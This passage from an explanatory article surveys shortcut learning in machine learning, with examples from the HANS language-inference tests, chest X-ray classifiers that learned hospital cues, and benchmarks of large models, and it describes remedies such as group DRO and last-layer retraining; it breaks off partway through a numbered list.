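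The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had classified every training image correctly, including all the exceptions. The margin account would predict this for a network that memorises exceptions, but another result complicates that account. A strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, did not by itself get the network to use the bird. When Sagawa and colleagues added this penalty, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% on the test.

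They found a larger gap in a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The correlation between hair colour and gender was already in the photographs, so pasting cannot have caused the gap. However, photographs of blond men may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to gender, and the researchers couldn't check this by putting the same hair on a different person.

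Waterbirds has since become a standard test for remedies. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which proposes one, calls it a popular benchmark.

### Answering without the first sentence

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. For each premise, a worker wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

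Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises to infer from, its accuracy should be about one in three. It got 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

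The clues came from the workers' habits. They often wrote contradictions by adding "nobody" or "never", and neutral sentences by inventing a purpose for an action. For entailed sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors".

The experiment proves that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a network that reads both sentences uses it. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full networks scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its score on the hard examples is far above chance, so it must have used the premise as well. The gap between the two scores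 suggests that it also relied on clues in the hypothesis, although the hard examples could be difficult in other ways.

Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word only in neutral and entailed examples, so it becomes a clue to those labels.

The finding has held up in other datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) recounts that Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference datasets, and on six of them hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label. Researchers now also train models on the hypothesis alone to check new datasets. The best hypothesis-only result on *AmericasNLI* (2021), a dataset based on SNLI and MultiNLI in languages with little available text, was 44.23%. Most models still did better with both sentences.

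### HANS and the word-overlap rule

Copying words from the premise is another clue. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether networks had turned this kind of overlap into a rule. Their test set, HANS, targets three versions of it:

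- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any sentence made from its words.
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would then entail "The artist slept".

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and the overlap rule correctly predicts this. Swapping the nouns in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which doesn't entail the same hypothesis because the judge paid the actor. The rule still predicts entailment because the word overlap hasn't changed. A model has to use the word order to tell the two cases apart.

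McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 such pairs from 30 templates, and the rule gave the right answer for half of them. They tested four networks trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language network at the time, which scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. All four were almost always right when the correct answer was "entailment", but most scores were below 10% when it wasn't. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so scores near zero point to a systematic rule rather than random errors.

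The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whichever answer was correct (75% and 77%), so they weren't just answering "entailment" whenever the words matched.

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the lexical overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a network could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation.

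When the researchers added 30,000 examples built like HANS to the training data, most networks did well on HANS. The networks could have memorised the templates, so the researchers also left some templates out of training and tested on those. BERT handled some of the missing templates correctly, but it scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow. The only passive examples left in the added data were ones where the hypothesis did not follow, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one that linked passive sentences to that answer.

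### The same tests on large language models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested general-purpose language models on HANS without training them on the task. They also planted new cues in MultiNLI, for instance by ending each hypothesis with a true but irrelevant negated statement, such as "and green is not red", which leaves the correct label unchanged. The table shows accuracy with a plain prompt. The three HANS columns cover only the pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

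| Model | MultiNLI | MultiNLI with negation | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 53.1% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 52.4% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4% | 38.1% | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% |

GPT-4 avoided the simple word-overlap errors that BERT had made, but it still made many errors on the other two rules. Mistral's HANS scores, which are almost as high as GPT-4's, are misleading because HANS counts "neutral" as correct whenever the hypothesis doesn't follow, and Mistral chose "neutral" too often on ordinary MultiNLI as well. On the HANS pairs where the constituent rule gives the right answer, Mistral scored only 48.8%.

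GPT-4 scored 31 points lower with the planted negation. Yuan and colleagues also found that it answered "contradiction" more often than before, which is the error that a shortcut based on negation would produce. The lower score alone could simply mean that the odd ending confused the model. Their test with premises rewritten in biblical English is harder to interpret, because an automatic rewrite can change the meaning and so the correct label.

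Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its constituent score from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered its subsequence score from 73.5% to 61.3%. Most of the other models improved with step-by-step reasoning on ordinary MultiNLI and on the misleading constituent pairs, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that it reduces reliance on shortcuts overall.

They also conclude that larger models use shortcuts more than smaller ones when the models don't reason step by step, but the evidence is mixed. With three worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2's constituent score fell from 33.1% for the smallest model to 1.6% for the largest. With no examples, the largest model scored higher than the smallest, 34.9% to 25.4%. The smallest also scored only about 40% on ordinary MultiNLI, so its better scores on misleading pairs may come more from guessing than from resisting the shortcut.

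These models date from about 2023, and later ones may do better. But HANS has been public since 2019, so a newer model could also do well because its training data included the templates.

### SpuriVerse

All the experiments so far test cues that researchers already suspected. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, worked backwards from mistakes instead. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and narrowed down a large set of questions in five steps:

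1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious cue could explain, which left 1,717.
3. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these and corrected the descriptions of the cues.
4. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in both sets.
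5. They kept a pattern if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the cue. This left 124.

One shortcut leads a model to answer that people walking with ski poles are skiing. The two most common categories of shortcut are relying on the most eye-catching object in the picture and relying on objects that often appear together.

The last step makes the causal claim more credible, but the 30-point threshold is lenient. With ten pictures in each set, it is a difference of only three pictures. A model that gets each picture right half the time, with or without the cue, would reach that difference by chance about 13% of the time. Among three such models answering independently, at least one would reach it about 34% of the time. Some of the 124 patterns may therefore be noise, although this calculation assumes the accuracy at which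 chance differences are most likely and ignores the earlier screening.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original image for each pattern. The best score was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, but the researchers had chosen the questions because it got them wrong. The other models also scored below chance, which suggests that they tended to pick the same wrong answers as GPT-4o.

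The generated pictures with the cue are a fairer test because GPT-4o made its original mistakes on other images. The reasoning models o4-mini and o3 scored 51.5% and 50.0% on these pictures, compared with 82.0% and 85.5% on random questions from the source benchmarks. That gap overstates the effect of the cue if the selected questions are also harder than average. Comparing each model's scores on matching pictures with and without the cue would have avoided this problem.

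Prompts helped somewhat. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features and asking it to describe them first raised its score on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on generated pictures for some of the patterns and tested them on patterns that were not in the training set:

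| Model and training | Original images, new patterns | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B, before | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Trained on pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Trained on a mixture with ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Trained on pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Trained on a mixture with ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

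Yang and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and the loss as a sign that they had needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. But the training pictures were built around cues that suggest a wrong answer, so the models could instead have learned to avoid whichever option looks most obvious. That rule would also work on the new patterns but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious option is usually right, so the loss of 14 to 17 points fits both explanations. Each test used only about 25 original images, although the researchers repeated it with five splits of the data.

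### How often the cues conflict in ordinary data

An experiment that sets two cues against each other shows that a model can take a shortcut, but not how many of its everyday answers depend on one. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that, for images, a conflict test measures which cue dominates when the two disagree. A network that follows texture in that test may still represent shape internally, and in a normal photograph of a cat, both shape and texture indicate a cat.

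HANS shows that following a shortcut can reduce a network's accuracy much more in use than on an ordinary test. Only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples, less than 0.07%, contradict the lexical overlap rule. A network could get every such example wrong and lose almost no accuracy on such a test. It would lose much more on documents full of passive sentences and conditional clauses, such as contracts.

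SpuriVerse starts from ordinary benchmark questions, but it doesn't provide a rate either. Its 124 patterns amount to about 1% of GPT-4o's errors. The true share could be higher, because GPT-4o did the first round of screening and may have missed cues it can't describe. The search also began with wrong answers, so it couldn't find cases where a shortcut led to the right one.

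## Failures in hospitals and other new settings

Researchers who plant a cue decide how often it misleads, but nobody decides this in ordinary use. When a network is moved from one hospital to another, the scanners, patients and staff habits all change at once. Some researchers audit one system closely, which can identify the cue it relies on. Others test many models on the same data from the old and new settings, which shows how often good test scores carry over.

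### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their dataset contained 158,323 scans from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | Scans | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
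| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai scans together had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two hospital systems and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

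The 0.931 was misleading even for the two training hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. The pooled score is higher because the network can also raise it by telling the hospitals apart. About 91% of the scans with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the scans without it came from NIH. If one scan with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan gets all those pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both scans come from the same hospital, so the rule ties, and each tie counts as half. The rule therefore has an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information from the X-ray itself, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

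The scans contain enough information for this rule. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the scan. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

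None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue, so Zech and colleagues varied how useful that cue was. They drew five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Each group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% but a different split of cases between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
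|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new scans from the training hospitals. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all, the network did as well on scans from Indiana as on scans from those hospitals. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the groups were otherwise alike.

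The experiment is weaker evidence that the shortcut made the network worse at reading lungs. All four unbalanced groups scored lower at Indiana than the balanced one, but Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced group's score (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. In the original comparison, the Indiana score of 0.815 was higher than the score within either training hospital. Most of the drop from 0.931 therefore seems to come from an inflated score on the training hospitals' pooled scans.

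The network trained only at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, while the one trained only at Mount Sinai had 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained. Labeling may explain part of these differences, because the Mount Sinai software counted a scan as positive whenever a radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

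Training and using a network at one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error on 6,254 test scans. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency scans with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

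Other shortcuts would still work at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that detects tubes could do well wherever doctors follow this practice, but it would fail in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

Many early systems for detecting COVID-19 were trained on data in which a scan's source perfectly predicted the diagnosis, unlike the pneumonia data, where the hospital was only a strong clue. All the positive scans came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive scans from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other web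 sources, and 112,120 negative scans from NIH.

They also built a second dataset that seemed less likely to contain shortcuts, because its positive and negative scans came from the same region of Spain. They trained the same kind of network on each dataset and tested it on both. The network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new scans from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish ones, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. The network trained on the Spanish data fell further, from 0.995 on new scans from its own sources to 0.70 on the first dataset.

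A drop like this could have causes other than shortcut learning. Scans that appear in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than routine scans, and a patient can test positive for the virus while having normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish scans so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The drop remained, and using simpler networks did not reduce it either.

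The researchers also warn that testing at new hospitals can miss shortcuts. In both datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and their networks could infer a patient's sex from X-rays at new hospitals too. A network could therefore use sex as a cue and keep some of its accuracy there. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. That estimate is less certain than the drop in performance itself, because they showed that a network can recognise a patient's sex but not how much the COVID-19 networks relied on it.

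*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested the data more directly. The researchers used networks designed to pick up a particular cue, such as image sharpness, and checked whether they could separate positive scans from negative ones. The networks could do this using sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. One of the three, BIMCV, supplied the positive scans in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. The negative scans in that dataset came from another collection, so combining the two may have created the shortcut. The three curated collections could still contain shortcuts based on cues that these networks can't detect.

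The harm to patients was probably limited. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that wide clinical use of the models was unlikely.

### What heat maps can show

Both audits used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image according to their influence on a network's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients. For pixel i of an image x, it calculates

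average of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here f is the network's output, x′ is a comparison image from the training data, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the comparison image with the real one in a proportion set by α and measures how sensitive the output is to the pixel in the blend. It multiplies this sensitivity by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images, and averages the result over many comparison images and values of α.

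Suppose a network's output is 3t + l, where t is the brightness of the metal token and l is the brightness of a patch of lung. If both equal 1 in the scan and 0 in the comparison image, a heat map gives the token a score of 3 and the lung patch a score of 1. This correctly shows that the token matters more. But the heat map doesn't show what the network responds to in those pixels, so it would give the lung patch the same score whether disease or the scanner's contrast setting made it bright.

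A map that highlights the lungs is weak evidence that a network detects disease. The sharpness shortcut in COVIDx affects the whole image, including the lungs, and the contrast shortcut would too. A patient's sex is also visible in many parts of a scan. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) makes the broader point in its title, and it fits the experience with X-rays, where a map only helps if someone recognises a highlighted region as suspicious.

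Maps that highlight something outside the lungs are more informative. DeGrave and colleagues' maps often highlighted the tokens, the image corners and the area around the shoulders, which gave the researchers specific guesses to test by editing the scans. When they swapped the tokens between a positive and a negative scan, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative scan rose from about one in a million to about one in two. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the output more.

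The swap in the other direction had a smaller effect. It lowered the output for the positive scan more than any of the random patches did, but the network's estimate of that patient's chance of having COVID-19 was still about 99%. The token influenced the network's output but wasn't its only cue. These figures come from one pair of scans, but the researchers later repeated the edits on a random sample and found the same tendency.

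They also trained a different kind of network to repaint positive scans so that they looked negative, and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but it also changed tokens and image borders. These changes alone show how the two groups of scans differ, but not whether the classifier uses those differences. However, the classifier reliably changed its answer for the repainted scans, so the changes included most of what it relied on.

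### Medical questions with the picture removed

Newer medical systems often answer written questions about an image, so researchers can test them by removing the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six such models on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% on the NEJM questions with images and 67.6% without them. On the *JAMA* questions, it scored 86.6% with images and 82.9% without them.

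These scores don't show a shortcut, because the description of a patient may legitimately be enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many ask only for the diagnosis. Each has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. The researchers then reordered the options, or replaced the wrong ones with irrelevant options from other questions.

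| Model | With image | No image | No image, options reordered | No image, all wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 31.4% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o scored below chance without the image because it often refused to answer, which is the sensible response. The other four models in the table scored far above chance. Since the questions contained no clue, the clue must have been in the options. The last column supports this, because the models' advantage vanished when the correct option was the only one kept from the original set. The models may have memorized published questions by their options, or they may have chosen the option that fitted best with the others. The experiment doesn't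 distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence from reordering the answers is weaker. After reordering, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image, a loss of 5.7 points, and eight more right with it. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as a sign that the model relies on the position of the answers and attribute the gain mostly to chance, but chance could account for much of both.

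The researchers also replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown", and GPT-5's score without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. They interpreted this as a strategy of eliminating options, but a rise of about five points is unsurprising, because guessing among four believable options instead of five raises the expected score from 20% to 25%.

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as a language network can use a premise it doesn't need. Gu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions by replacing the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers.

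The same scores show that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have given its old answers and scored at most 16.7% after the swap. Its score of 51.7% means that it changed its answer on at least 35% of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. Measuring reliance on the text would require knowing how often a model kept the answer that the old image supported.

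The models' explanations did not reliably show what information they had used. In a manual review, Gu and colleagues found correct answers that described features of images the model had never received. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made most of the models less accurate. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may refuse to answer more often when an image is missing.

### The line between old and new accuracy

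Audits usually examine systems that somebody already suspects, so they can't show how common these failures are. Measuring that requires testing many models on naturally occurring shifts in data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) supplied a set of such tests. One tests whether a model can recognise animals at new camera-trap locations. Others use satellite images from later years and tissue samples from a new hospital.

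Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used these three tests and several others to survey more than 3,000 trained models. The models ranged from simple methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, to large neural networks. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on an in-distribution test against its accuracy on the new data. On most datasets, the points fell close to a straight line.

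The line appears after a transformation called the probit, which turns an accuracy into a position on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Suppose a shift lowers every model by 0.5 on this scale. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy then gets 63% on the new data, one with 90% gets 78%, and one with 99% gets 97%. The ranking stays the same, and the more accurate models lose less accuracy.

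Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for the satellite images. Changing the size of a network, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line. For the camera traps, R² was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among the others.

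*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses this pattern to estimate a model's accuracy on new data that nobody has labelled. The method measures how often two models give the same answer to an image, which requires no labels. The paper reports that if the rates of agreement on old and new data fall on a line, the accuracies do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. An engineer can then choose the model with the best in-distribution score and estimate how well it will do on the new data.

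Although the line shows that improvements carry over to new data, it doesn't show that models avoid shortcuts or that shortcuts matter less than the audits suggest. If every model relied on the background to a similar degree, they would all lose accuracy at new locations and could still form a perfect line. The gap between that line and equal accuracy would include the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Miller and colleagues leave open whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the best way to improve accuracy on new data.

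### Equal scores from different rules

The tissue samples are the clearest exception in the survey. The task was to detect whether a small patch of tissue contained a tumour, and the hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced this spread but did not remove it. Training on ImageNet first did not tighten the relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital.

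Part of such a spread can come from the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe how retraining a network with another seed can leave its test score the same but change its behaviour in stress tests. They call this underspecification, because the data and training procedure don't determine which of several equally good rules the network learns.

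The two-weight model shows how this can happen. With the same strengths as before (1 for the core feature and 2 for the spurious one) and no mismatched training examples, the loss is zero whenever the core weight plus twice the spurious weight equals 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training moves the weights to the nearest such pair, so the final weights depend on the starting weights.

| Starting weights (core, spurious) | Final weights | Matched example | Mismatched example |
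|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| −0.2, 0.1 | 0, 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

All three runs give perfect outputs on every example that resembles the training data. On an example that breaks the correlation, only the first run is right. If some training examples broke the correlation, all three would eventually reach the same weights.

Random seeds can't fully explain the varied results on the tissue samples, because the results still varied widely when Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten training runs. The design of the model must matter too. On the datasets with a tight linear relationship between test scores and scores on new data, separately trained models with similar test scores also did similarly well on the new data. Underspecification is a risk in some tasks, but in others test scores can still help predict performance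 in new settings.

### When averages hide a reversal

Other studies found that models with better test scores sometimes do worse on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported this for several real datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Many researchers who study new settings pick models by in-distribution accuracy, so in these cases they discard the models that would have done best on the new data.

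In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) described one way that higher accuracy on familiar data can come with lower accuracy on new data. It requires both wrong labels in the training data and many nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the task. A model can use these details to memorise the wrong labels, and they can then push its answers in the wrong direction on new data. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error, but only for linear classifiers.

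Models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on part of a new dataset, even when they are more accurate on the new dataset as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the overall trend can result from averaging over very different kinds of examples. They used a method called OODSelect to search the new data for subsets where the trend does not hold, and found such subsets in widely used benchmarks.

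Both findings can be true. Suppose a test at a new location has 1,000 images, and a familiar cue is misleading in 100 of them.

| Model | In-distribution test | 900 other images | 100 misleading images | All 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 20% | 83% |

For every ten points a model gains on the in-distribution test, its score at the new location rises seven points over all 1,000 images but falls twenty points on the misleading ones. Model C is the best choice if later use has the same mix of images as the test. If more than a third of the images were misleading, model A would be the best choice, and higher in-distribution scores would go with lower overall scores at the new location.

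So a benchmark can show a reassuring line simply because it contains few misleading images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of many popular benchmarks. The test data in these benchmarks differ from the training data, but not in a way that turns a helpful cue into a harmful one. For example, testing a network at a new hospital that uses the same tokens for the same kinds of patients would reward it for reading the tokens, even if the scanners and patients were otherwise quite different.

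Because the search for subsets looks for reversals, it can find some by chance. If models A and C made their mistakes independently, A would be right and C wrong on about 117 of the 1,000 images. Those images would form a subset on which the weaker model scored 100% and the stronger one 0%, even if they had nothing in common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that their subsets are semantically coherent, meaning that the examples in them have something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A firmer check is whether the reversal also appears in models that were not used to choose the subset.

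## Trials of methods meant to prevent shortcuts

A better score on familiar data can come with heavier reliance on a shortcut, so researchers have looked for training methods that discourage shortcuts directly. These methods differ mainly in the information they require. Some require a label for the spurious feature of every training example, some require data from several settings, and a few reportedly require neither. Methods that use more information tend to score higher, so a ranking by score partly reflects how much labelling each method assumes.

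### Group distributionally robust optimisation

With a group label on every training image, a developer can aim at the worst group instead of the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced Waterbirds, solves

min over θ of (max over g of L_g(θ))

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss on group g. The same problem can be written as

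min over θ of (max over q of Σ q_g·L_g(θ))

where the shares q_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The two are equivalent because the sum is largest when the worst group has the whole share.

Training alternates between two steps. The first multiplies each group's share by e^(η·loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The second updates the network's weights, multiplying each example's gradient by its group's share. Suppose two groups start with shares of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2.1. With η = 0.5, the shares become 0.27 and 0.73, then 0.12 and 0.88 after another step with the same losses. An older algorithm picked the group with the highest loss each time, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

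The two-weight model shows why reweighting can work. Giving matched and mismatched examples equal influence is like setting α to 0.5. The initial push on the spurious weight, β_s(2α − 1), is then zero, and the model never learns the cue.

Group DRO can fail when a large network fits every training example. The loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so changing the groups' shares has almost no effect. Without extra regularisation, group DRO scored 41.1% in the worst group of the celebrity photographs, the same as standard training. Sagawa and colleagues report no improvement on the other datasets either, although its worst-group score on Waterbirds was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for standard training.

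Strong regularisation helps group DRO because a network that can't fit every training example has to get some wrong. In standard training, those errors fall on the rare groups, which barely affect the average loss, so a heavy penalty on large weights cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%. Early stopping had a similar effect, with 86.0% for group DRO and 6.7% for standard training.

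Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and test. The gap was 15.4 points for waterbirds on land, which had 56 training examples, and 1.0 point for landbirds on land, which had 3,498. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

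Sampling the four Waterbirds groups equally often achieved much of group DRO's gain without changing the groups' shares during training. After a wider search over settings, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, against 91.4% for group DRO. The difference was larger on MultiNLI, where the groups combined the label with the presence of a negation. Equal sampling scored 64.8% there, slightly below standard training at 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%. Equal sampling seems to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

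### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO changes how the whole network trains. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that retraining the last layer is often enough. The earlier layers compute features of the image, and the last layer weights them to produce an answer.

They first trained ResNet-50 networks in the standard way on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

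| Training images | Usual test images | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched bird recognised birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. The network in the last row had no chance to learn the background shortcut, yet it did about as badly on the usual images as the network trained on 95% matches. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore lower worst-group accuracy even without a shortcut.

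Retraining the last layer takes three steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the standard way.
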